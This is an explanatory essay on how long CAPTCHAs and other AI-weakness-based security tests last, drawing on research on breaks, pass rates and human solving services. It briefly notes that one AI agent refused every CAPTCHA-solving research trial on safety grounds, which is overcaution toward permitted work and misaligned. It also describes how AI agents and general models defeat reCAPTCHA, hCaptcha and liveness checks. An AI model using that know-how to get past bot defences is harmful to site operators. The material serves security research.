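# How long security tests built on current AI weaknesses stay valid

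## What is a security test built on an AI weakness?

A weakness-based test is a security test that people pass and machines fail because of something AI cannot yet do. In the early 2000s, for example, anyone who wanted a free Yahoo email account had to read a warped word in a picture and type it into a box. Most people could read the word, but the programs of the day mostly could not. The test protected Yahoo against bots, automated programs that were signing up for thousands of accounts a minute at the free email services, according to von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) in *CAPTCHA*.

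The most common kind is the CAPTCHA, an automated test, usually on a website, that is meant to let people through and keep programs out. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, a human judge questioned a person and a computer and tried to tell which was which. In a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer, so, oddly, the program sets and grades a test it could not pass itself, as von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) note in *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*. The search engine AltaVista was using distorted text to protect its page for submitting web addresses in 1997, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, and the Carnegie Mellon group coined the name in 2000.

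### What the tests protect

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Slashdot recorded voters' network addresses to stop repeat voting, but students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times. The next day, students at MIT wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

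The problem there was that one person could act as thousands, and most weakness-based tests guard against some version of it. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) lists fraud, spam, scraping (bulk copying of a site's content), mass account creation and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on one account after another). Ticket sellers have the same problem with resellers' bots. In April 2026, Google made its reCAPTCHA service part of a larger product, which *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes as offering protection from registration and login to payment and checkout. Identity checks are different because a single impostor who gets through may do all the damage.

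Operators worried about the volume of automated abuse do not expect to stop every bot. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of them only want to make the abuse unprofitable, and may count a test as a success even if some bots occasionally pass. The human pass rate is the share of people's attempts that succeed, and the machine pass rate is the share of programs' attempts that succeed. The test is useful while the first is high and the second is low. Once programs pass as often as people do, the test still takes visitors' time but no longer distinguishes people from programs.

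Even a CAPTCHA that no machine can solve gives limited protection, because a bot can send it to a hired person. Adler and colleagues put the price at fractions of a cent per CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA therefore deters only abuse that earns less than that per attempt, and this has been true for as long as people have sold this service.

### The 2003 proposal

Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and Nicholas Hopper of Carnegie Mellon and John Langford of IBM turned this practice into a theory, which they presented to cryptographers. A cryptographer picks a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring a very large number, and proves that anyone who breaks the system could also solve the problem. Von Ahn and his colleagues proposed to do the same with unsolved problems in AI.

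"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a set of questions with answers, together with a rule for drawing questions at random. Some fraction of people must be able to answer them. The problem is hard if no current program solves it at a stated rate within a stated time, and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. A CAPTCHA is a test that at least a stated share of people pass with at least a stated probability, and any program that passes it above some lower rate could be used to solve a hard AI problem.

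The second property needs a proof, and MATCHA, one of the paper's constructions, shows how the proof goes. The tester holds a public library of pictures. It shows the visitor one of them next to a distorted picture, and the visitor says whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Suppose somebody has a program that does this well. Given any distorted picture, they can run the program against every picture in the library and choose at random among those it accepts as matches. This lets them recover an original from its distorted version, which is the AI problem that was supposed to be hard. If the library holds N pictures and the program passes the test at rate η, the recovered picture is the right one at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)) of the time. For 1,000 pictures and a pass rate of 99%, that is about 4.7%, against 0.1% for a blind guess. A program that always answers "same" passes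 half the time, and at that rate the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The proof shows that if the picture problem is hard for programs, so is the test. It doesn't show that the picture problem is hard, and for that the four had only the opinion of people working in the field. They acknowledged that nobody can prove a program can't pass a test that people pass, because the human brain is itself a program that passes.

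They also required the test's code and data to be public, with only the random choices hidden, so that an attacker who beats the test does it by getting better at the underlying task and not by finding out a secret. This leads to the best-known part of the proposal, which the group called a win-win. Either the test stands and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody defeats it and a useful AI problem has been solved. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo's test roughly 80% of the time, and von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as progress in reading text.

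### What the argument leaves out

When Mori and Malik's program succeeded, computer vision research advanced, but Yahoo's sign-up page became less secure. An operator needs a test to last at least until a replacement is ready, but the argument that either outcome is a win applies equally to a test that survives ten years and one that survives ten weeks. The definition doesn't predict how long a test will last, because it refers only to current programs and current opinion. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually, and that there was no way to tell whether their own problems would "withstand the test of time".

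The CAPTCHA researchers proposed switching to a different problem whenever a program solved the old one. This can work because a visitor must reply to a CAPTCHA within a short time, so a program written next year cannot undo this year's sign-ups, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades. But switching requires a supply of suitable problems, and the same paper gives reasons to think the supply is small. A program must be able to generate the questions and determine the answers. That ruled out most tests of understanding text, because programs were about as poor at writing sensible paragraphs as at recognising them. Logic puzzles looked promising, and the group had built a test called Bongo based on the pattern puzzles of the Russian scientist M. M. Bongard. But by 2003, they reported, programs solved Bongard's puzzles more reliably than people did. Their magazine article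 still presented Bongo as an example of a CAPTCHA the following February. Two decades later, Adler and colleagues expected it to become steadily harder to design tests that all people find easy and AI cannot pass.

Cryptographers can also make their problems harder without replacing the system, for example by moving from 1024-bit to 2048-bit numbers when the smaller ones become too easy to factor. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that AI problems can't be scaled up this way, and suggested repetition as a partial substitute. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time, but a person who passes 90% of the time gets through two rounds only 81% of the time. With many rounds and a pass mark set between the human and machine pass rates, a tester can tell people from programs with near certainty however small the gap, but the number of rounds needed grows with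 the inverse square of the gap. If the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 10, each visitor faces something like 25 times as many puzzles, and visitors would leave long before finishing them.

Theory doesn't predict when a test will expire, so the dates have to come from the historical record. A test's published break is the first public report that machines pass it at or above a stated rate. Its withdrawal is the date its operator stops using it. These can be far apart, so a test's lifetime, the time from its release to its expiry, depends on what counts as expiry. An unbroken case is a test with no published break yet, so we know only that its lifetime exceeds its current age. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time, such as a year, that an unbroken test will be broken.

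### Three families of test

Recognition tests ask what a distorted word, picture or recording contains. The group's Gimpy test showed seven warped dictionary words in one image, and the visitor had to type any three. Pix showed six pictures of the same object and asked what it was. Because the picture library had to be public, a program could have looked the pictures up, so the designers proposed distorting them first. Nancy Chan of the City University in Hong Kong was the first to build a version with distorted speech. Audio tests serve people who cannot see the picture. They are the usual example of a fallback, the alternative test that an operator offers to people who cannot take the main one. A program can also ask for the fallback, so the protection is only as strong as the weaker test.

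In a later recognition test, described in *reCAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues showed website visitors scanned words that text-recognition software had failed to read, and the visitors' answers helped to digitise old books. They described the task as one "that computers cannot yet perform". Multimodal models, which are AI models that take in images or sound as well as text, now read distorted text easily. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on a set of CAPTCHA types, and four of them read the distorted text correctly every time.

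Puzzles that need reasoning or interaction require the visitor to work something out or move something, such as finding the rule that separates two groups of shapes, dragging a piece into a gap, or putting scrambled tiles back in order. The attacker usually uses an agent, an AI system that sees a screen and acts on it by clicking, dragging and typing. An agent looks at the page, acts, and checks what has changed, repeating this until it submits an answer or runs out of time. It can understand a puzzle and still fail by clicking slightly off target or losing track of which pieces it has moved. The four models with perfect scores on text managed between 22% and 56% on a task that required clicking icons in the right order. Song and colleagues also built versions that accept a correct answer only when the recorded clicks and drags fit a plausible way of reaching it. Stronger models can struggle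 too. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of a Claude model, powerful enough for Anthropic to restrict access to it, that took so long on an odd-one-out picture test that the test expired.

A liveness check tests whether a living person is at the camera or microphone, for instance when a bank asks a new customer for a selfie alongside an identity document, or puts them on a live video call. It depends on limits in what a machine can convincingly produce, whereas recognition tests and puzzles depend on limits in what a machine can take in and act on. A related concept is the tell, an observable sign that AI produced a person, voice, image or text, such as a face that smears when a hand passes in front of it. A tell is often just something that a person on the other end of the call has learned to look for. It falls outside the 2003 definition because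 nobody generates or grades it automatically, but it also depends on an AI weakness and stops working when that weakness goes. Adler and colleagues already counted selfie checks and live video calls among the measures that often fail against highly capable AI, and urged institutions to reconsider how far they trust selfies without other evidence.

### Tests that rest on a secret or a device

Other security tests require something the visitor holds, such as a password or a key stored in a phone. Anyone who has it gets in, and a capable program without it does no better than a crude one. The personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues propose, digital tokens certifying that the holder is a person, combine this with an offline check, such as showing up in person or presenting a physical document. The secret is protected by mathematical problems that neither people nor AI systems know how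 to solve efficiently, so in principle its security does not depend on what AI in particular finds difficult. That security is less independent of AI than it was in 2003, when von Ahn and colleagues used the difficulty of factoring 1024-bit numbers as their standard example of an assumption that everyone accepted. In November 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had cut the cost of attacking keys of that length in RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, while keys of 2048 bits and longer remained secure. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US standards institute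 NIST, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies urged faster adoption of those standards.

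## When does such a test count as expired?

People call a test "broken" when a specialist program built or trained for it passes in a laboratory, when a general model passes without special training, when machines start to pass at least as often as people, or when the operator withdraws it. These events can be years apart.

Google's reCAPTCHA shows a picture grid to visitors it suspects are bots and asks them to pick out, say, every square with a bus. Google introduced the tickbox that leads to the grid in December 2014. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) reports that a specialist program solved 70.78% of the puzzles in 2016, and a later one came close to 100%. General models took much longer. An agent built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged 60.7% across 26 kinds of CAPTCHA. In September 2026 Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported passing 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions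 with free general models that nobody had trained on CAPTCHAs. Google still uses the grid. It moved reCAPTCHA into its Fraud Defense product, but the checks stayed the same, as *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The grid therefore lasted one to two years if a test expires when specialist programs can pass it, and about ten if it expires when general models can. If a test expires only when its operator withdraws it, the grid has not expired yet.

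The nearly perfect specialized model could sort the separate pictures in a grid into only 13 kinds of object, so a fourteenth kind would have stopped it until someone retrained it. A general model can be asked to find any kind of object, so an operator gains little by changing the pictures.

On hCaptcha, a rival of reCAPTCHA, general agents have not fully caught up with specialist programs. The specialist program in *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021) passed more than 95% of 270 live challenges. Five years later, Ousat and colleagues found that browser agents without a dedicated CAPTCHA solver still failed hCaptcha's hard puzzles. The comparison is rough, because the 2021 challenges were simple picture sorting and the 2026 ones needed finer judgement. One agent, Perplexity's Comet, also refused every trial on safety grounds, so its score of zero doesn't measure its ability.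 The Claude model did attempt an odd-one-out picture but ran out of time, as Capelouto also reported in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026).

Withdrawal dates are the easiest to look up, but they depend on business decisions as much as on AI. According to Rijo, Google stopped using distorted words as reCAPTCHA's default test in December 2014, deprecated them in May 2016 and shut them down on 1 April 2018. Programs could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy by 2014, so some websites kept a defeated test for more than three years. The network company Cloudflare dropped reCAPTCHA in April 2020 because of privacy concerns and Google's decision to charge for it.

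### How low must the machine pass rate be?

Early limits on how often programs could pass were very low. In 2004 Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, asked for a test that people pass more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01% of the time. "Human interaction proof" was another name for a CAPTCHA, and both men worked at Microsoft, which used such tests to protect Hotmail.

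The limit on a program's pass rate comes from comparing the cost of one automated attempt, c, with the cost of having a person pass the test once, h. A program with pass rate p needs 1/p attempts per success on average, so each success costs c/p. This is cheaper than hiring a person when p is greater than c/h, which Chellapilla and Simard put at 1 in 10,000.

A year later, in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) raised the target pass rate for people to about 90% and considered the case of spam. Paying a person to pass the sign-up test for an email account added at most about 0.002 cents to the cost of each message later sent from it. Spammers charged or earned at least 0.0025 cents per message, and many made five to ten times that. The test therefore barely deterred spammers who paid people to pass it, and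 a program that could pass it for less would remove the remaining deterrent. Chellapilla and colleagues warned that a test with pass rates of 90% for people and 1% for programs might still be too weak.

Under the 0.01% limit, Yahoo's early test counted as broken on the day it appeared. It took its words from a list of 561, so a program that ignored the picture and guessed a word from the list would be right about 0.18% of the time, 18 times the limit. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) called the old goal too ambitious because random guesses can succeed, and counted a test as broken once a program solved 1% of its CAPTCHAs. They also called for at least 1,000 CAPTCHAs that the program had not seen before, so that it needs at least ten correct answers to qualify and one easy picture can't determine the result.

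The 1% standard applies only to the CAPTCHAs that the program chooses to answer. Websites usually limit attempts from each network address, so a sensible attacker skips the pictures its program is unsure about. A program that answers one picture in five and gets 1% of those right meets the standard, although it solves only 0.2% of all the pictures it sees.

### Why the limit on attempts matters

A program that passes a test 1% of the time will succeed about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. At a 0.01% pass rate, it will succeed about once. Because expected successes equal attempts times pass rate, a website that allows a tenth as many attempts gains as much as one that makes its puzzle ten times harder for programs. If the website allows five attempts a day from each IP address, an attacker needs 2,000 addresses to make 10,000 attempts in a day, and addresses cost money. Without a limit, one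 computer can make all the attempts, and an attacker willing to wait does as well with a 1% pass rate as with a much higher one.

Limits on attempts stop working when the pass rate is high. If attempts are independent, a 1% pass rate gives about a 5% chance of at least one success in five attempts. At 43.5%, the rate of Sivakorn and Gottlieb's weaker model on single puzzles, the chance is about 94%. The website can't allow only one attempt, because roughly one person in five gets a reCAPTCHA picture puzzle wrong and would be locked out.

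Published rates also differ in what they count. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's free models solved 58% of the easier puzzles and 43.5% of the harder ones under strict marking, yet passed 92.6% of live sessions. A session could include up to 20 puzzles, and Google marked more leniently than they did. Comparing one researcher's rate per puzzle with another's rate per session can therefore make a change of unit look like progress.

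### People against machines in 2023

Knowing when machines match people requires knowing how well people do. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) checked which tests 200 popular websites used, then had 1,400 online workers solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. The main study gave 1,000 people ten tests each: two settings of reCAPTCHA, two of hCaptcha, two games from Arkose Labs, a slider puzzle from Geetest and three kinds of distorted text. Half the participants knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. The other half thought they were testing account sign-up forms, and took 26.7% longer on average.

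Searles and colleagues compared their own measurements of people with machine figures from earlier papers. They did not run any programs themselves.

| Test | People: seconds | People: correct | Programs: seconds | Programs: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, tickbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
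| hCaptcha, pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | no figure | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose games | 18–42 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

They concluded that programs can beat people on speed and accuracy across all these types, which is more than the table supports. It has no machine result for the Arkose games and no human accuracy for the slider. The 85% and 71% in the tickbox row are also the shares of participants whom Google showed only the tickbox in the easy and hard settings, so that row appears to measure how much Google trusted the visitor's browser rather than anyone's skill.

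People are better at reading distorted text than the table suggests. Nobody had the correct answers, so Searles and colleagues showed each picture to three people and measured how often at least two of them agreed. Ignoring capitalization raised the agreement from 65% to 85% overall, and to 93% on the simplest kind, which is still below a program's 99.8%. The lead on reCAPTCHA pictures is only four points and the numbers come from separate experiments, so I would call it a draw.

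Operators can also change how soon a test reaches parity between humans and programs by adjusting its difficulty. When Searles and colleagues switched hCaptcha from its easy to its difficult setting, human accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.6%. If programs lose less accuracy than humans do, the harder test reaches parity sooner.

### Paying people to pass

Attackers can get past even a perfect test by hiring people to solve it, usually through a service that sends the puzzle to a worker and returns the answer in time for the website to accept it.

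Krebs on Security (2010), a security news site, described a service called Captchabot that charged $1 for about 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs and claimed a success rate of at least 80%. Its workers in China, India and Eastern Europe earned pennies an hour. Prices have hardly changed since. The seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested in 2026 charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000. One of the largest, 2Captcha, advertises reCAPTCHA solutions at $1.00 to $2.99 per 1,000 and uses people when its software fails. All seven services passed the reCAPTCHA tickbox test in all 100 trials. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha, and on its hard setting one passed every time and the other 58% of the time.

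Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that a CAPTCHA can be judged in purely economic terms. On this view, a machine's pass rate matters once machines solve CAPTCHAs for less money than people do. At $1 per 1,000 human solutions, the 100 successes in the example above would cost ten cents, so a program with a 1% pass rate is worth running only if 10,000 attempts cost less than that. The 0.01% limit is appropriate against an attacker who can make a million attempts for ten cents.

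The same calculation shows why a general model's first success may change little. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also tried a commercial AI assistant, which got 95.5% of the easier reCAPTCHA puzzles right at an average cost of $0.15 each. That is at least thirty times what a solving service charges, so no attacker with a budget would choose it. Their free models ran on an ordinary laptop and cost almost nothing per puzzle.

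### Why the dates mislead

A test may have been vulnerable for years before anyone publishes a way to break it. Microsoft had used one distorted-text test since 2002, aiming to keep programs' success rate below 0.01%. In *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, Yan and El Ahmad (2008) estimated that a program could pass it more than 60% of the time. The step that the designers had tried to make hardest took an ordinary desktop computer about 80 milliseconds, so someone could very probably have broken the test a few years earlier.

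Bursztein and colleagues published breaks of 13 tests on the same day in October 2011, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported breaking any of them before. The tests share a date because the group broke them all with one tool, which took at least a year to write but then broke the last three in under three hours.

Attackers who defeat a test have good reason to keep quiet about it. Ousat and colleagues found signs of undisclosed automation in the response times of solving services. Some services returned reCAPTCHA solutions in 4 to 11 seconds, which they took as a mark of full automation. Others needed 40 to 90 seconds, which fits the use of a person or a real browser. Nobody outside the fast services knows when their software started to work.

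A test can also be counted as expired too early. A program that solves stored pictures in a laboratory may still fail on a live website, which also checks the visitor's browser and limits retries, so a published break can come before any real damage. A test's design can also change while its name stays the same. Chellapilla and Simard's program passed Google's sign-up test 4.89% of the time in 2004, which is a break by either threshold. But Bursztein and colleagues listed Google's test as unbroken in 2011, apparently because Google had changed the design by then. Each redesign should start a new lifetime, but operators rarely announce redesigns.

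Google's test and reCAPTCHA's distorted words were still unbroken after the 2011 study. reCAPTCHA's words had been in use for about four years by then, so their lifetime was known only to be longer than that.

An average lifetime should include tests that have not yet been broken, because leaving them out makes tests look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose six tests out of ten broke after an average of three years and the other four still work after eight. The average lifetime of the broken tests is three years, but the average for all ten is at least five, and it will rise for as long as any of the four remain unbroken. Statisticians have methods for handling lifetimes that are only partly known, but those methods need the unbroken tests in the data.

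A test's lack of a known break is strong evidence that it still works only if somebody has tried to break it. Bursztein and colleagues failed to break Google's test and reCAPTCHA with a tool that had beaten 13 others, which is evidence that those two tests still worked. A small website's home-made puzzle may have no published break because no researcher has looked at it.

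## How long did distorted-text tests last?

In 1997, websites began asking visitors to read distorted text, and Wikipedia stopped only in 2026. Individual designs stayed secure for much less time. Researchers broke Yahoo's first test within two years of its release, and a later Yahoo test within eight months. But operators often kept using a test long after somebody had broken it.

### Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy at Yahoo

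In September 2000 Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon that programs were entering Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise products and collect personal information, according to Robinson's *Up to the Challenge* (2002). The group developed Gimpy and an easier version, EZ-Gimpy, which showed one warped word on a cluttered background. Yahoo chose EZ-Gimpy, largely because people had so little trouble with it. According to CRN's *Researchers Develop Identity Checks To Battle Web Bots*, published in 2002 in the month Hotmail introduced its own test, Yahoo had started using its test the year before, in 2001.

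Programs soon began passing these tests. Ari Juels of the security company RSA told CRN that he had designed one that could pass AltaVista's test once in 500 tries. Henry Baird and Monica Chew adapted ordinary text-recognition software to pass Gimpy about 20% of the time. Their program always succeeded on the same pictures, so an operator could have defended the test by leaving those pictures out. A September 2002 program by Mori and Malik, at Berkeley, passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time. It succeeded on different pictures from run to run, which ruled out that defence.

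In 2003, Mori and Malik published the full study, *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*. They generated 200 EZ-Gimpy pictures with the test's public code, adjusted their programs on nine and tested them on the other 191. A program that looked for letters first and then assembled words got 158 right (83%), and one that looked for whole words got 176 (92%). On the harder Gimpy, where a visitor had to name three words, the whole-word program passed 33% of the time. That figure rests on only 24 pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 18% and 53%, but even 18% is far above any threshold people have proposed.

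Blum told Robinson that he was delighted. Manber said that as an academic he thought the result was nice, but that for Yahoo there was "more work to be done". Blum and von Ahn were confident that they could design something better, whereas Malik doubted that any test based on reading characters would last long. Malik's forecast was good for single designs but less good for such tests as a whole, since another eleven years passed before a program could read the hardest distorted text almost perfectly.

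Mori and Malik wrote that Yahoo could no longer use EZ-Gimpy to keep bots out, though Yahoo was still using it at the time. The exact date Yahoo dropped it is unclear, but by early 2008 Yahoo had switched to strings of letters with lines drawn through them.

### Why designers crowded the letters

To read a warped word the traditional way, a program must find where each letter begins and ends, then identify each letter. By 2005, Microsoft researchers had found that neural networks identified single letters at least 95% of the time under every distortion they tried, even heavy warping. Finding the letters was much harder for programs, so test designers concentrated on making that step difficult.

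Microsoft's test used eight capital letters and digits. A program that recognises each separated character correctly 95% of the time gets all eight right about 66% of the time. Microsoft's limit was one pass in 10,000 attempts, so nearly all the protection had to come from making the characters hard to separate. A program that separated them correctly in one picture out of 6,600 would reach the limit.

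Microsoft added random arcs that looked like pieces of letters, Yahoo drew angled lines that joined the letters, and Google pushed the letters against each other. *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, by Yan and El Ahmad, examined all three. They collected 100 of Microsoft's pictures in the summer of 2007, used them to build a program, and tested it on 500 new ones. The program separated the characters correctly in 92% of them. Yan and El Ahmad did not run the recognition step, so their overall pass rate of 61% is an estimate, calculated by multiplying 92% by the 66% above. It is probably an underestimate, because the letters on Microsoft's live site were less warped than those in Microsoft's own experiments.

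Microsoft learned of the break in September 2007, and at its request Yan and El Ahmad did not disclose it until 10 April 2008. In February 2008, a security firm analysed a bot that was opening Windows Live Mail accounts with a 30–35% success rate. The bot sent each picture to a remote server for an answer, and outsiders could not tell whether software or hired people were solving them, so April 2008 is the safer date for the published break. By October 2011, Bursztein and colleagues were referring to "the old Microsoft captcha", so Microsoft had replaced the design by then.

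Yahoo reacted faster. In January 2008 a Russian security team claimed, without giving details, to have beaten its test, which drew lines across the text, about 35% of the time. Yan and El Ahmad estimated that a program could manage about 60%. They warned Yahoo, and last saw the test in use on 8 March. That month Yahoo introduced a replacement that crowded the letters together and varied their number. By the time the paper appeared in October, Yan and El Ahmad had estimated a pass rate of 25.9% against the replacement. Google's test did better, with an estimated pass rate of 8.7%, because Yan and El Ahmad's program separated the letters in only 12 of 100 pictures. Google appeared to have fixed the flaw before publication.

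Crowding also made the tests harder for people. When letters touch, "cl" can look like "d" and "rn" like "m", and even a careful visitor can't then be sure of the answer. Yan and El Ahmad found such ambiguous pairs in 6% of Google's pictures in 2007 and in about 10% of those from Yahoo's new test.

### Fifteen tests in 2011

In 2011, Bursztein and colleagues attacked 15 schemes with a general tool, and the results showed how much a scheme's security depended on the details of its design. For each scheme, they downloaded 11,000 pictures and paid online workers to type the answers. They trained the tool on 500 of the pictures and tested it on 1,000 others. About 100 labelled pictures were enough to show whether the tool could break a scheme.

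Most of the designs that relied on busy backgrounds gave little protection. The program got 66–73% of its answers right on four of them (Authorize, Blizzard, Captcha.net and the US National Institutes of Health), 42% on Reddit's and 2% on the one used by Skyrock, a French social network. Lines through the letters held the rate to 16% at CNN, 20% at Digg and 35% at Slashdot. Crowding the characters together gave both the best and the worst results. It protected Google and reCAPTCHA completely, but the program got 5% right at Baidu, 43% at eBay and 93% at the file-sharing site Megaupload. eBay's digits were very regular, which undid much of the protection from crowding.

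Skyrock is a borderline case. The program attempted only 30% of its pictures and got 2% of those right, so it solved about 0.6% of all the pictures. Skyrock's test was still broken by the 1% standard of Bursztein and colleagues, which applies to attempted pictures, but a site that strictly limited attempts might not have noticed the attack.

According to The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011), Digg had already switched to reCAPTCHA by 2 November, about two weeks after the study that broke its earlier test came out. When a site switches like this, more websites depend on the few tests not yet broken, so attackers have more to gain from beating them.

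### Programs that do both jobs at once

The 2011 study advised designers to crowd the letters or draw lines through them, and to vary the length and size of the text. Bursztein and colleagues later warned on their web page that this advice was obsolete because general techniques for breaking text tests now existed.

*The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) combined separating the letters and recognizing them, which had been successive steps, into one. Its program considers many ways of dividing a picture, scores how well the pieces read as letters under each, and picks the best overall reading. Crowding the letters together had worked because programs had to fix the boundaries before identifying the letters. Once a program could evaluate both together, it could usually detect a wrong boundary because the resulting pieces made no sense as letters.

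They trained the program the same way for every scheme, on fewer than 1,000 pictures each, and tested it on about 1,000 new ones. Five schemes appear in both studies.

| Scheme, as it stood in 2011 | 2011 program | 2014 program |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 5% | 39% |
| CNN | 16% | 51% |
| eBay | 43% | 51% |
| Wikipedia | 25% | 28% |
| reCAPTCHA | 0% | 23% |

The 2011 figures cover only the pictures that the program answered, so the real improvement is larger than the difference between the columns. On Wikipedia, for example, the older program answered 57% of the pictures and got about 14% of all of them right. The 2014 paper's abstract gives 33% for reCAPTCHA, but its results table gives 22–23%.

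Redesigns didn't help much. Baidu had switched to hollow letters by 2013, and the program's pass rate rose to 55%. Google had distorted reCAPTCHA's words more aggressively, and the rate stayed at 22%. Yahoo's test was the hardest, with a pass rate of about 5%, but it still counts as broken.

To find out whether more crowding could restore the gap between people and programs, Bursztein and colleagues generated six-letter tests at eight different spacings and had online workers solve 2,000 at each. As the letters moved closer together, both people and the program became less accurate. Where the spacing was tight enough to bring the program's success rate close to zero, people were right less than 20% of the time. Chellapilla and colleagues had warned in 2005 that the "sweet spot", where a test is easy for people and hard for programs, might not exist. By 2014, it had more or less disappeared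 for crowded letters. The experiment covers only one font and one kind of distortion, so it doesn't rule out a better text test, but crowding had been the strongest defence available.

Google got an even stronger result against its own test, reCAPTCHA. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) describes a system Google built to read house numbers in street photographs for its maps. It uses a deep convolutional neural network, a program that learns layers of visual patterns from labelled examples. A single network finds the number, separates the digits and recognises them, working directly from the pixels. The system read nearly 100 million house numbers. When Google's researchers applied the same approach to the hardest category of reCAPTCHA's distorted text, it transcribed 99.8% correctly.

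Much of the difference between 22% and 99.8% is probably due to data. Bursztein and colleagues mention that in their own experiments with similar networks, very large training sets dramatically improved results on some reCAPTCHA pictures. Google owned the test and could obtain as many examples as it liked, so in 2013 an outsider with fewer than 1,000 pictures was in a much weaker position. By 2018, however, about 500 real pictures were enough to train an effective program against the text schemes of the most popular websites.

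### reCAPTCHA's distorted words, 2007 to 2018

reCAPTCHA's text version opened in May 2007, and its first published break depends on which version one counts. In December 2009 Jonathan Wilkins reported weaknesses that let a program solve 18% of its puzzles. Chad Houck prepared a talk for a hacking conference in August 2010 about a program that managed 10%. Google changed the test shortly before he spoke, and his adapted program then solved 31.8% of the new version, which he called easier.

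The 2011 study's general tool, which scored zero against reCAPTCHA, was tested on the latest in a series of designs, some of which had already failed. In 2012 another group published a program written specially for the 2011 design, and Bursztein and colleagues give the program's pass rate as 40.4%. This weakens the case for treating a failed attack as evidence that a test is sound, even when the attackers are as capable as these were.

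Announcements are an unreliable guide too. In October 2013 the company Vicarious said it had a general program for solving CAPTCHAs, but gave none of the details others needed to check the claim. Von Ahn was unimpressed and said he saw such claims every few months. By one count there had been 50 since 2003. Dating a test's failure from the first claim would often put it too early, while dating it from the first paper with a full method would often put it too late.

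reCAPTCHA's distorted words were plausibly broken as early as December 2009, by the 1% standard, or as late as December 2013, when Google's own network could read them almost perfectly. Google switched them off in spring 2018, more than eight years after the first date and more than four after the second.

### From break to withdrawal

Wikipedia took the longest to replace its distorted-text test. The test was already in use when the 2011 study found that a program could get 25% of its answers right. Bursztein mentions working on a new test for Wikipedia in *The art of breaking and designing captchas*, so the weakness was known. Wikipedia did not move to hCaptcha until 2026, more than 14 years after the study was published.

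A break in a research paper can't have forced that change, or the change would have come much earlier. The delay may be partly because the break gave attackers little they didn't already have. Bursztein and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that their program was complicated and would cost more to reproduce than hiring people to solve the puzzles. The test may also have lasted longer because Wikipedia's editors can undo a bad edit, whereas an email provider cannot take back spam that has already gone out. A test that programs can pass a quarter of the time still stops the crudest bots, which don't try to read the picture.

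Many smaller websites never withdrew their tests. For *The Matter of Captchas* (2024), Ousat, Schafir and colleagues looked for text CAPTCHAs on the login, contact and comment pages of popular sites. They found more than 3,000 sites whose tests a program could probably solve, over 30% of them in government, finance or health. They then tried one program on designs it had not seen in training. In the laboratory it solved 80% of the pictures from 13 such designs when it could guess more than once. On the live sites it solved nearly 20% on the first attempt. The live figure is the better measure of the danger, and that rate is enough for an attacker trying stolen passwords on thousands of sites a day.

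Ousat, Schafir and colleagues note that nobody had ever formally declared text CAPTCHAs obsolete. When a large operator such as Google withdraws a test, it announces the date. But nobody tells a clinic or town council that installed a free text test in 2010 that the test no longer keeps bots out, and the page looks the same as before. Public withdrawal dates therefore come mostly from large operators, and they probably understate how long broken tests stay in use.

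### Dates and lifetimes

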